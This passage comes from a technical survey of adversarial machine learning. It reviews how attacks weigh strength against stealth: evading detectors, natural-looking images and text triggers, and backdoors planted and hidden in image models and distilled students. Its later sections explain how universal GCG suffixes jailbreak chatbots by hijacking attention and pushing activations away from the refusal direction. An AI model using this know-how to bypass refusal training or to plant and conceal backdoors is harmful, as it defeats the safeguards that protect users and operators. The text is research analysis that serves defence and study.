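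Yun and colleagues also measured the conflict between the goals directly. For 1,000 successful adversarial images, they compared the gradient for causing a wrong label with the gradient for lowering the reconstruction score. The median cosine was −0.762, and the cosine was negative for 99.8 per cent of the images. These gradients clearly conflict, whereas in Bui and colleagues' attack on four classifiers, every pair of gradients agreed on average. This difference is to be expected, because classifiers trained on the same images share weaknesses, while a detector is meant to react to the changes that fool the classifier.

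At a cosine of −0.762, the orthogonal step keeps about 65 per cent of the original gradient's length. The conflict was therefore strong, but the attack could still make progress on one goal without harming the other. However, the reconstruction score is only one of the detector's two scores. The gradients of the two scores were nearly unrelated, with a median cosine of −0.053 and a sign that varied from image to image.

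### Detectors trained on attacks against themselves

Defenders responded by applying adversarial training to the detector. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) present RADAR, a method that leaves the classifier unchanged. They first train a separate network to tell ordinary images from images altered by PGD. Then they repeatedly attack the classifier and the detector together with orthogonal steps, and train the detector to flag the resulting images. They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 classes of ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 16/255. They used only 50 ImageNet classes because this training takes much more computation than ordinary adversarial training.

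Before the second stage, the detectors recognised plain PGD images almost perfectly but failed against attacks designed to evade them. The table gives the average success of these attacks across the six designs, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

| Dataset | Orthogonal, before | Orthogonal, after | Selective, before | Selective, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 1% | 85% | 2% |
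| SVHN | 98% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

The highest success rate against any retrained detector was 6 per cent. Lapid and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random ordinary one. Under orthogonal attacks on CIFAR-10, the average AUC rose from 0.13, far worse than guessing, to 0.98. Most detectors also kept an AUC of at least 0.99 when paired with a classifier that was not used in their training.

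RADAR leaves the classifier unchanged, so the classifier itself avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Lapid and colleagues say that RADAR avoids this trade-off, but the whole system does not, because its detector rejects about one ordinary image in twenty at the threshold they used to measure attack success.

A more serious doubt is whether their attacks were strong enough. The attacks generally became less successful as the limit on the perturbation grew. A thorough attack cannot do this, because every perturbation allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so the search at the larger limit must have missed perturbations that would have worked. Success against the weakest detector reached 17 per cent at some smaller limits, so an attacker allowed 16/255 could do at least that well by changing the image less. The step size of 0.03 may have contributed,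 because it was nearly half the 16/255 limit (0.063) and left little room for fine adjustment.

The loss curves are also ambiguous. Before the retraining, the attacker's loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Afterwards, it levelled off early at values orders of magnitude higher. This may be a sign of resilience, as Lapid and colleagues believe, but the curve would look the same if the detector's gradients had merely become a poor guide for the attacker. Attacks that don't rely on gradients could help distinguish the two explanations, but the study used only gradient-based attacks.

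Lapid and colleagues' comparison of RADAR with older detectors adds little independent evidence. Their figures for the honeypot defence, DLA and SID are exactly 100 per cent minus the attack success rates reported by Bryniarski and colleagues, so they apparently reused those results instead of repeating the attacks. The earlier attacks aimed for a chosen label, whereas those on RADAR could succeed with any wrong label.

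A related defence has produced much more modest results. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copied the classifier and trained the copy, as a verifier, to recover the correct label from images that attack both models. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. They then attacked the finished system on three datasets, including STL-10, which contains somewhat larger photographs in ten classes. The table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the verifier, at a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent.

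| Dataset | PGD on both models, limit 8/255 | Attack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3 | Most robust of four older detectors, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7% |

The verifier clearly improves on the older detectors, but more than half of the images in the PGD test still passed it. Two other attacks with the same limit on pixel changes, neither used in training, gave almost identical rates. Training against attacks on both models accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In a CIFAR-10 comparison, 99.8 per cent of the images passed a verifier without this training and 53.8 per cent passed one with it. The verifier's robustness reduced its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, of which it labelled 85.7 per cent correctly, compared with 93.4 per cent for the classifier.

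The high rates under the $\ell_2$ limit suggest that the training does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation, but part of the difference may come from how much change each limit allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.7, while an $\ell_2$ limit of 3 allows one almost twice as long. For STL-10 at its original size of 96 by 96 pixels, the same calculation gives 5.2, so the $\ell_2$ limit is tighter. This would explain why the $\ell_2$ attack did worse than PGD on STL-10 and far better on the other two datasets.

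Differences in training can't easily explain the gap between RADAR's result and the verifier's, since both methods train against attacks on the classifier and detector together. RADAR's detector only has to notice that someone has altered an image, which may be easier than recovering the image's label, as the verifier must. But attacks on the verifier were also harder, because they had to produce a chosen label, and they still succeeded far more often. Given the signs that RADAR's attacks were weak, its near-zero success rates are the less reliable of the two results. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test RADAR, so its robustness remains unsettled. They also attacked their own verifier without selective or orthogonal steps, so even the 57 per cent success rate on CIFAR-10 may be too low.

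## Attack strength against natural appearance

An adversarial input may have to get past a person who looks at it as well as a detector. Fooling the model and looking ordinary to the person are goals that can compete. Making inputs look ordinary clearly weakened attacks in experiments with generated images and with text triggers designed to read naturally. The loss of strength was much smaller for backdoors, where the attacker also influences the model's training.

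### Realistic images from a generator

A small perturbation leaves a photograph looking mostly natural. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN to produce whole images that look real but that a fixed classifier gets wrong, rather than perturbing existing photographs. This attack is not universal in the sense used so far, because although one generator can produce any number of adversarial images, they share no pattern that an attacker could add to other inputs.

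The generator receives an intended label $y$, such as the digit 7, and produces an image $\hat x$. Its ordinary GAN loss falls as the images become more realistic. A second loss compares the classifier's score for the intended label with its highest score for any other label:

$$\ell_{\text{adv}} = f(\hat x)_y - \max_{c\neq y} f(\hat x)_c$$

This loss is negative once the classifier scores a wrong label above the correct one. Dunn and colleagues first minimised the sum of the two losses, starting from a randomly initialised generator, and measured the cosine between the two gradients at every step. The cosine tended towards −1 during training. Random vectors of the same dimension would rarely have a cosine more than 0.001 from zero.

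The conflict looks even stronger than the one Yun and colleagues measured between fooling a classifier and evading its detector, but part of it follows from minimising the sum of two losses. Where training settles, the two gradients cancel, so their cosine is −1 unless both are zero. The measurement shows that the goals competed where training ended, but they may compete less elsewhere. When Dunn and colleagues started from a generator already trained for realism, the gradients conflicted far less. Their explanation is that adversarial examples exist close to almost any image, so a search that starts from realistic images does not have to go far.

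Starting from a realistic generator was the first of three changes to the method. The second was to replace the sum with a product:

$$\ell = s(\ell_{\text{real}})\cdot s(\ell_{\text{adv}}), \qquad s(u) = \begin{cases} 1+e^{u} & u \le 0\\ 2+u & u > 0\end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{real}}$ is the ordinary GAN loss. The product, like Bui and colleagues' goal-based weighting, puts less weight on a goal that is already met. At $\ell_{\text{adv}} = -5$, the weight on the misclassification gradient is 0.7 per cent of its value at the decision boundary.

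Even so, the misclassification gradient dominated. Nearly all the images soon fooled the classifier, but they looked noticeably unrealistic. The third change therefore applied the combined loss on a random tenth of the training steps and the realism loss alone on the rest. An attacker can raise that share to fool the classifier more often or lower it to make the images more realistic, so the attacker still has to choose how to weight the two goals.

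The main test used handwritten digits and a classifier with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. Paid online workers judged that 80 per cent of the images that fooled the classifier still showed the intended digit. Other workers had to pick the generated image out of ten, and missed it 50 per cent of the time. They would have missed perfectly realistic images 90 per cent of the time. The miss rate for the same generator before adversarial training was 53 per cent, so the attack seems to have reduced realism by only three percentage points. The comparison probably understates the reduction, because both figures count only images that the classifier got wrong, and an ordinary generator's misclassified images are likely to be among its oddest.

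Against a classifier without the guarantee, the success rate was 90 per cent and workers missed 60 per cent of the images. Both figures were ten percentage points lower against the more robust classifier. Since the method was the same, the optimiser is unlikely to explain the difference.

On ImageNet, attacks aimed at a chosen label typically lowered the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, from 70 to 12. Dunn and colleagues speculated that longer training would recover some of the realism, but did not test this. The score comes from an image classifier, so images designed to fool a similar classifier could lower it without looking much worse to a person.

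### Text triggers that read naturally

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied fully universal triggers, where the attacker puts the same phrase in front of many different texts that share a correct label, such as positive reviews. Unconstrained triggers, which the next section covers, tend to be strings of unrelated words. The words in one such trigger had an average frequency of 14 in the classifier's training data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary inputs, so even a crude filter could catch it.

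To avoid this, Song and colleagues searched only among phrases from a text generator trained on ordinary sentences. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. The attack adjusts the vector to raise the classifier's loss, and projects it back whenever it moves too far from its starting point. Naturalness is therefore mostly a constraint, like the limit on perturbation size in PGD. The attack uses a weighted sum of strength and fluency only at the end, to choose among the finished candidates.

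The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers on test examples that the trigger search had not used. One labels film reviews as positive or negative. The other determines whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. All the triggers are eight words long.

| Correct label | No trigger | Natural trigger | Unconstrained trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
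| Negative review | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Second sentence follows | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neither | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Contradiction | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

The natural triggers were weaker than the unconstrained ones in four of the five cases, by 3.3 to 11.4 points, but they still had most of the same effect.

Natural triggers disguised the attack only partly. When human judges compared a natural trigger with an unconstrained one, 78 per cent of their answers favoured the natural trigger and 11 per cent the unconstrained one. When triggers were attached to ordinary texts and judged one at a time, 44 per cent of texts with natural triggers passed as natural, compared with 23 per cent for unconstrained triggers and 83 per cent for unaltered texts. The method therefore closed about a third of the gap between unconstrained triggers and unaltered texts.

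Requiring triggers to look natural may weaken the attack more than the accuracy figures suggest, because a phrase that makes sense can change the correct answer. If the second sentence follows from the first, it may no longer do so once the attacker puts a new claim about other people in front of it, and a classifier that changes its answer may be correct. The trigger behind the zero in the third row was a phrase of this kind. Song and colleagues barred a list of sentiment words from the review triggers, but a phrase about an accident or a sad event can still make a review more negative without using any of them. Meaningless strings change the correct answer less often.

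Some loss of strength is expected, since the best fluent phrase cannot be stronger than the best string of any kind. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the two attacks searched in different ways. Song and colleagues tested whether more attempts would make the unconstrained attack's triggers more natural. They ran its search from 256 starting points and chose the final trigger by the same mix of strength and fluency, but the triggers became no more natural.

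The natural triggers also transferred to other models, but unevenly. Triggers computed on an LSTM network lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones, compared with 62 and 74 points on the LSTM itself.

### Backdoors and the use of MGDA

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally unless an input contains the attacker's trigger, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. In the standard case, the trigger is designed to be universal, so one pattern works on any input. Unlike a universal perturbation, which exploits a weakness the model already has, a backdoor relies on one the attacker created.

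A backdoor attacker has to tamper with the model as well as the input, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) consider a disadvantage in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. In return, the trigger can be tiny. They planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier that responded to a single pixel. It worked on 99 per cent of images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 69.1 to 68.9 per cent.

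In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the attacker alters the code that computes the training loss but never sees the data or the finished model. The model must learn both its ordinary task and the backdoor, and the attacker may add a third loss that hides the backdoor from a defence. The best fixed weights for these losses depend on the data and the model, so the attacker cannot find them by trial and error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead used the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which sets the loss weights from the gradients during training.

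They compared MGDA with equal fixed weights on a model that reads two-digit numbers. One trigger makes the model multiply the two digits, and another makes it add them.

| Training | Ordinary task | Multiplication backdoor | Addition backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.8% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Equal fixed weights | 94.5% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| MGDA | 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.2% |

MGDA improved results on all three tasks by 1.4 to 2.0 points. The paper's text gives a gain of at least 3 per cent on the ordinary task, but its table shows 1.6 points. The paper compares MGDA with only one set of fixed weights, and an attacker who could tune the weights might do as well. MGDA clearly gives a good result without tuning, which matters to an attacker who has only one attempt.

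The result contrasts with Bui and colleagues' attack on four classifiers, where MGDA did worse than equal weights because it gave most of the weight to one architecture with small gradients. Here all the gradients come from one network. The goals also conflict less, because the ordinary task and the backdoor require different labels only for inputs that contain a trigger. A network with many parameters can learn both rules, while a perturbation with a tight size limit doesn't have that flexibility.

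Hiding the backdoor from defences only slightly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. In a separate ImageNet test, this accuracy fell by 0.9 per cent when the attack evaded a defence that searches for small triggers, and by 0.3 per cent when it evaded one that examines which parts of an image the model relies on. The backdoor still worked on more than 99 per cent of images in both cases.

### A set of compromises

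Those tests concern concealment from software. In *LADDER*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) also studied the trigger's appearance, for an attacker who can only tamper with training data and knows nothing about the victim's model. They first tried a weighted sum on CIFAR-10, with weight $\alpha$ on the attack's success and $1-\alpha$ on keeping the trigger small. As $\alpha$ rose, the attack failed less often but the trigger grew, so the two goals conflicted.

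Nearly all of the change came between $\alpha = 0.425$ and $0.475$, and repeated runs at 0.45 gave widely different triggers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between attack strength and natural appearance and to unstable gradient descent. The shape of the trade-off may also be responsible. If no weight makes a compromise optimal, as in the earlier detector example, a small change in the weight makes the solution jump from one extreme to the other.

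LADDER keeps a collection of candidate triggers and scores each one on three objectives, without weighting them into a single score: success on a surrogate model, small size, and placement in image frequencies that should survive processing such as compression. An evolutionary algorithm recombines and randomly varies the candidates, then gives priority to those that no other candidate dominates. This rule alone would also keep useless triggers, since nothing dominates an invisible pattern that has no effect. LADDER therefore uses the attacker's preferred range of results to choose among the remaining candidates.

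In tests on CIFAR-10, LADDER's trigger was the smallest of eleven, with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.32. Spread evenly over the image, that changes each pixel value by about 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The trigger worked on 99.99 per cent of images. The largest trigger had a norm 20 times as large but worked no more often, so greater visibility did not make these attacks more successful.

A trigger's size also did not determine whether it survived blurring, compression and changes in brightness. Average success after such processing was 90.2 per cent for LADDER, 32.6 per cent for the second-smallest trigger and 42.9 per cent for the largest. LADDER places its trigger in the coarse, low-frequency features of an image, which survive this processing better than fine detail. When Liu and colleagues let the same search use other parts of the frequency range, the average fell below 19 per cent.

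Liu and colleagues also present the result as showing that evolutionary search works better than the weighted sum. This remains unproven, because their weighted sum optimised patterns of pixels, while LADDER optimised patterns of frequencies. The choice of frequencies strongly affects LADDER's performance, so a fair test would give both optimisers the same kind of trigger.

### When a smaller trigger costs strength

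An attack with a small trigger can stay strong only if the model has learned to respond to the trigger. Wang and Zhao (2025) tested this in *BackWeak* for knowledge distillation, where a small student network learns to imitate a large teacher. The attacker publishes a teacher with a backdoor, and the victim trains a student from it on clean data. Wang and Zhao suspected that the triggers in earlier attacks of this kind were really universal perturbations. To check, they tried the triggers on models without a backdoor, where a true backdoor trigger should have almost no effect.

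Their own trigger passed the test. On the untouched CIFAR-10 teacher, it raised the rate at which the model predicted the attacker's label by less than 5 points. They compared it with a simplified version of an earlier attack, SCAR, at different limits on the change to each pixel value:

| Limit | Success on student, BackWeak trigger | Success on student, SCAR-type trigger | Effect of SCAR-type trigger on untouched teacher |
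|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 97.4% | 4.5% | 14.4 points |
| 16/255 | 99.5% | 32.5% | 69.7 points |
| 24/255 | – | 61.2% | 88.0 points |
| 32/255 | 99.5% | 87.1% | 89.8 points |

When the limit was tightened from 32 to 8 steps, BackWeak lost two points and the SCAR-type attack lost more than 80. The comparison is not quite even, because the SCAR-type attack has the harder task of making the student respond to the trigger while the teacher ignores it. But Wang and Zhao found a similar pattern in their reconstruction of another attack, ADBA, which does not have this requirement. As they penalised the size of ADBA's trigger more heavily, its success on the student fell from 91.6 to 6.7 per cent, and its effect on the untouched teacher fell from 85 points to zero.

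A pattern that exploits a model's existing weaknesses must be large to work, while a trigger planted as a backdoor can be much smaller. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) describes a trade-off between attack success and visual stealth in choosing the trigger's intensity, but it reports a highly effective backdoor with an almost imperceptible trigger.

Concealing BackWeak's trigger slightly reduced the teacher's accuracy on ordinary images. At the tightest limit on trigger size, the backdoored CIFAR-10 teacher labelled 87.2 per cent correctly, compared with 89.1 per cent at the loosest and 90.6 per cent before the attack. On 50 classes of ImageNet, the backdoor always worked on the teacher, but its success rate on one type of student was 72.6, 42.8 and 67.4 per cent at limits of 8, 16 and 32 steps, so trigger size did not determine success on the student.

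The trigger's effect on clean models mattered more there. When Wang and Zhao kept the limit at 16 steps but let that effect rise from 7 to 21 points, success on the same type of student rose from 42.8 to 88.8 per cent. An attacker who wants a trigger that does nothing to clean models may therefore have to accept a lower success rate, even when the trigger's visibility stays the same.

A theoretical result suggests that at least part of the trade-off for backdoors is inherent in the problem, regardless of the attacker's optimiser. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives how strong a trigger must be to reach a given success rate. The required strength scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for a linear model and as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for a simple network that learns its own features, where $\pi$ is apparently the poisoned share of the training data. Cutting $\pi$ to a sixteenth therefore requires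 a trigger four times as strong in the linear model but only twice as strong in the network. Trained models followed these laws on synthetic and real data, but they are much simpler than the networks in the other experiments, so the exponents may not carry over.

On this account, an attacker who poisons fewer examples needs a stronger trigger, and so exchanges one kind of concealment for another. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of backdoors on four datasets and three architectures, warns that an attack can look stealthy by one measure and leave conspicuous traces elsewhere. Liu and colleagues had found this in two earlier attacks, whose triggers were almost invisible in the image but left clear marks in its frequency spectrum.

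## Text suffixes that work on many prompts

Song and colleagues' natural triggers were a constrained version of an attack published a year earlier. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) extended universal perturbations from images to text. In 2023 other researchers used the method to find suffixes that would make chatbots answer requests they were trained to refuse. Later studies of these suffixes give the most detailed account so far of why one string can work on many prompts.

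### Triggers for classifiers and for GPT-2

Wallace's team put the same three words in front of positive film reviews, and a classifier's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46 per cent and a ten-word trigger to 13. Lengthening a trigger therefore strengthens the attack, much as raising the size limit does for an image perturbation.

Adding a single word was enough to make classifiers trained on SNLI, a dataset for the sentence-pair task that Song and colleagues also attacked, fail on almost all pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. Average accuracy on these pairs fell from about 90 per cent to less than 1. This was partly because some words occur in SNLI mainly in contradictions, and the classifiers had learned to treat them as signs of a contradiction. Wallace and colleagues also took three of the words most strongly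 associated with contradiction from the dataset's statistics, without any search, and each one cut accuracy on the same kind of pair to below 4 per cent.

Accuracy fell less on pairs that really were contradictions, by 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers predict "follows" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger cannot exploit that tendency, because it cannot increase the overlap in every pair.

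Experiments on reading-comprehension models, which pick out the answer to a question from a paragraph, showed that the input can limit how often a trigger works. The trigger contained a false answer, and the attack succeeded if the model picked exactly that answer. This happened for 44 to 48 per cent of "who", "when" and "where" questions. When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, the rate rose to 100 per cent, so the removed words, which differ from one question to the next, had been preventing the attack about half the time.

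Wallace's team also attacked GPT-2, an early text generator, with a trigger that made it produce racist text, and 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-2's internal representations of this trigger and of various sentences. The trigger lay close to the text it was optimised to elicit, and to similar text that was not used in the search. Triggers for two conspiracy theories lay near sentences on both sides of the argument, and the text they elicited took either side. Triggers of this kind seem to control the topic of the output more than the opinion it expresses. The evidence covers only three triggers and comes mostly from how sentences clustered after the researchers reduced the representations to fewer dimensions.

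### One suffix against refusal training

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) sought a single suffix that would work on many requests. Each request needs its own answer, so they could not aim for one particular answer, a difficulty that the attack on GPT-2 did not have. They aimed instead for an opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it, because a model that starts this way usually continues.

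Write $x^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th prompt, $y^{(j)}$ for the agreeing opening that belongs to it, and $s$ for a suffix of $\ell$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. The universal attack is then

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{V}^{\ell}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_j(s), \qquad L_j(s) = -\log p\big(y^{(j)} \mid x^{(j)}, s\big)$$

This is the familiar weighted sum with equal weights, except that the attacker now minimizes the losses. The main difference from images is that $s$ is discrete. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, but can only replace one token with another. Zou and colleagues' method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to list promising replacements, measures the loss for a sample of them and keeps the best.

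Minimising the summed loss can favour a suffix that works on none of the prompts. Suppose there are two prompts, and three candidate tokens give them losses of (0.2, 3.0), (3.0, 0.2) and (1.5, 1.5). The third token has the lowest sum, but it gives each target opening a probability of only 22 per cent. The first gives one opening 82 per cent and the other 5 per cent, so it probably works on one prompt. With images, an attacker might find a better compromise by moving part of the way from one solution to another, but there is no token halfway between two others.

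Zou and colleagues start the sum with a single prompt and add another once the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Unlike in the 2016 algorithm for images, the earlier prompts stay in the sum, which discourages changes that undo an earlier success. The objective is still indirect because it covers only the opening of the response. In later tests, some suffixes made a model agree to a request and then refuse it in the next sentence.

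### Suffixes computed for a single instruction

A suffix can work on many prompts even if the attacker computed it for only one. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, computed 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chatbot from Google, using a single harmful instruction for each. They then tried every suffix on 741 instructions, nearly 900,000 combinations, and used a trained classifier to grade the answers. They define a suffix's universality as the share of instructions on which it succeeds. Universality was above 2 per cent for most suffixes and between 20 and 60 per cent for the strongest.

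This range let them look for the cause by comparing strong suffixes with weak ones. All the suffixes came from the same search on the same model, so any difference between the two groups is a possible explanation.

The researchers first located where a suffix has its effect. In a transformer, the type of network behind these chatbots, every token has a vector that the network updates layer by layer. Only attention moves information between tokens' vectors, so a suffix can act only through later tokens' attention to it. Those later tokens include the template tokens, a few fixed markers that the chat software adds after the user's message to signal the start of the model's turn.

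In the knockout test, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from one group of later tokens to the suffix, in every layer. Almost every attack failed when they blocked attention from the template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked it from the answer's opening words.

The suffix does more than make the model begin its answer by agreeing. Blocking the path stopped more than 60 per cent of the attacks for most suffixes even when the agreeing opening was already written into the model's answer, so the attacks don't fail only because that opening is missing.

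The researchers used a patching test to check whether the same path is enough to make an attack succeed. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same instruction, then ran each failed prompt with the attention output at its template tokens replaced by the values from the successful one. This turned most of the failures into successes. The change must come from the suffix, because the instruction's own vectors are the same in both prompts: the instruction comes before the suffix, and in these models a token's vector depends only on what precedes it. Some attacks still failed, and extending the patch a few tokens into the answer helped slightly, so a small part of the effect lies elsewhere.

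### Attention dominance

Having found the path, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the information arriving at its end comes from the suffix. The attention output $Y$ at the last template token is a sum of vectors, one contribution $Y_i$ from each token $i$ up to that point. For a group of tokens $\mathcal{T}$, such as the suffix or the instruction, the dominance score in a given layer is

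$$D_{\mathcal{T}} = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} Y_i,\ Y \big\rangle}{\|Y\|_2^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$, the instruction contributes $(-1, 1)$, and the other tokens contribute nothing. The total is $(2, 2)$, so the suffix scores $8/8 = 1$. The instruction scores 0 because its contribution is at right angles to the total. A score near zero therefore means that a group of tokens adds little in the direction of the total, though it may add something in other directions.

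Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text, including random words, ordinary sentences, requests about style and a jailbreak written by hand. Each was placed after the same 30 harmful instructions. The dominance of the GCG suffixes, averaged over the upper half of the layers, was more than 1.5 times that of the others, and the instruction's score was much lower. They call this hijacking. It happens partly because the attention weights in each part of a layer add up to 1, so weight that goes to the suffix is not available to the instruction.

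Although the instruction loses its influence so completely at the template tokens, the tokens of the answer can still attend to it directly. This is presumably how the model's answer stays on the subject.

They averaged the dominance of each of 350 suffixes over a set of instructions and compared it with the suffix's universality. The rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. They chose that layer using ten instructions and found similar values on twenty others, so the correlation is not an artifact of that choice. There was no correlation in the first and last layers.

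The link also held among attacks that the model refused, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that dominance is high merely because the attack worked. The pattern was similar on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Ben-Tov and colleagues conclude that dominance is an essential property of highly universal suffixes. Their data support this, because the most universal suffixes all had unusually high dominance. But dominance alone is a poor predictor of how widely a given suffix will work, since the rank correlation of 0.55 between dominance and universality accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in the ranks.

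The researchers used this finding to design a defence that requires no training. For every prompt, the defender shrinks the largest 1 per cent of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. The defender need not know whether the message contains a suffix, or where. The researchers tested the defence on 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes, and measured any loss of performance on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, and on AlpacaEval, which grades answers to ordinary instructions.

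| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change on MMLU | Change on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points | −2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.7 points | −1.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |

Attack success fell by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4. (The paper's text gives a factor of up to ten, but its table does not support that.) Since ordinary answers hardly suffered, this is further evidence that dominance helps cause the attack's success. The evidence that the method works as a defence is weaker, because the suffixes came from searches on the unprotected models. An attacker who knew of the defence could search for new suffixes that defeat it, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with perturbations for their retrained image classifier.

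### The refusal direction and the push away from it

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied where a suffix moves a model's internal state. They used the chatbots Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each of 100 harmful questions, they ran GCG from 100 random starts, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 questions, for a total of 990,000 suffix-question pairs per model. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human judges in 98.65 per cent of the checked cases.

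Their measures rest on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. To find it, a researcher records the model's activations (its internal vectors) at the last token of many harmful and many harmless prompts, in a suitable layer, and subtracts the averages:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding this vector to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. For a prompt with activation $a$ that becomes $a'$ once the suffix is attached, Ball and colleagues define three quantities:

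- Refusal connectivity is $\langle a, v\rangle$, which shows how strongly the prompt activates the refusal direction before the attacker adds anything.
- Suffix push is $\langle a, v\rangle - \langle a', v\rangle$, the drop along that direction when the suffix is attached.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of $a' - a$ at right angles to $v$.

If $v = (1, 0)$ and the suffix moves the activation from $(5, 1)$ to $(2, 5)$, the connectivity is 5, the push is 3, and the orthogonal shift is 4.

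The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts whether a suffix works on a prompt from all three quantities. It also allows for some prompts being easier to attack, and some suffixes being stronger, for reasons the three quantities don't capture. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

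| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Push was the strongest predictor of success on every model except Vicuna. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama-3.2. Orthogonal shift was a much weaker predictor. By itself, it correlated with success on all four models, but when it was considered together with the other two predictors, the sign of its effect varied by model. Part of its apparent effect was probably due to push, if suffixes that produce a large push also tend to produce a large orthogonal shift.

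The rows for push and connectivity may reflect the same fact. By definition, connectivity minus push is the activation's final position along the refusal direction. A prompt that starts higher needs a larger push to end up equally low, which would give connectivity a negative coefficient and push a positive one. On this reading, a suffix works when it brings the activation low enough, wherever it started. When Ball and colleagues used connectivity as the only predictor, its effect was significant only on Vicuna, as one would expect if the starting point matters mainly in relation to the push.

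Unlike the other models, Vicuna answers some of the harmful questions without any suffix. The regression covers all 100 questions, so these answers seem to count as successes for every suffix that left them unchanged. That probably exaggerates the role of connectivity for Vicuna.

### Why similar prompts do not share suffixes

Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between two questions explains little of whether a suffix computed for one works on the other. They measured the similarity of every pair of questions, once from the attacked model's own activations and once with a separate model built to compare sentences. Similarity explained at most 4.8 per cent of the variance in success, and practically none on Vicuna. Its effect was statistically significant in every case, but with 990,000 observations even a tiny effect is significant.

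By contrast, the complete regression, which also included the identity of the question and the suffix, explained between 61 and 79 per cent. Some questions were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many questions. Similarity is a property of the pair, so it reveals little about how vulnerable a single question is or how widely a single suffix works. Some suffixes even failed on the question for which GCG had computed them but worked on others.

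The account of refusal explains this. A suffix that weakens refusal need not contain anything about the subject, because the prompt supplies it. The trigger for GPT-2 had to supply the topic itself, so it lay close to text on that topic. However, all 100 questions were harmful requests, and similarity might matter more in a more varied collection.

### How dominance and push fit together

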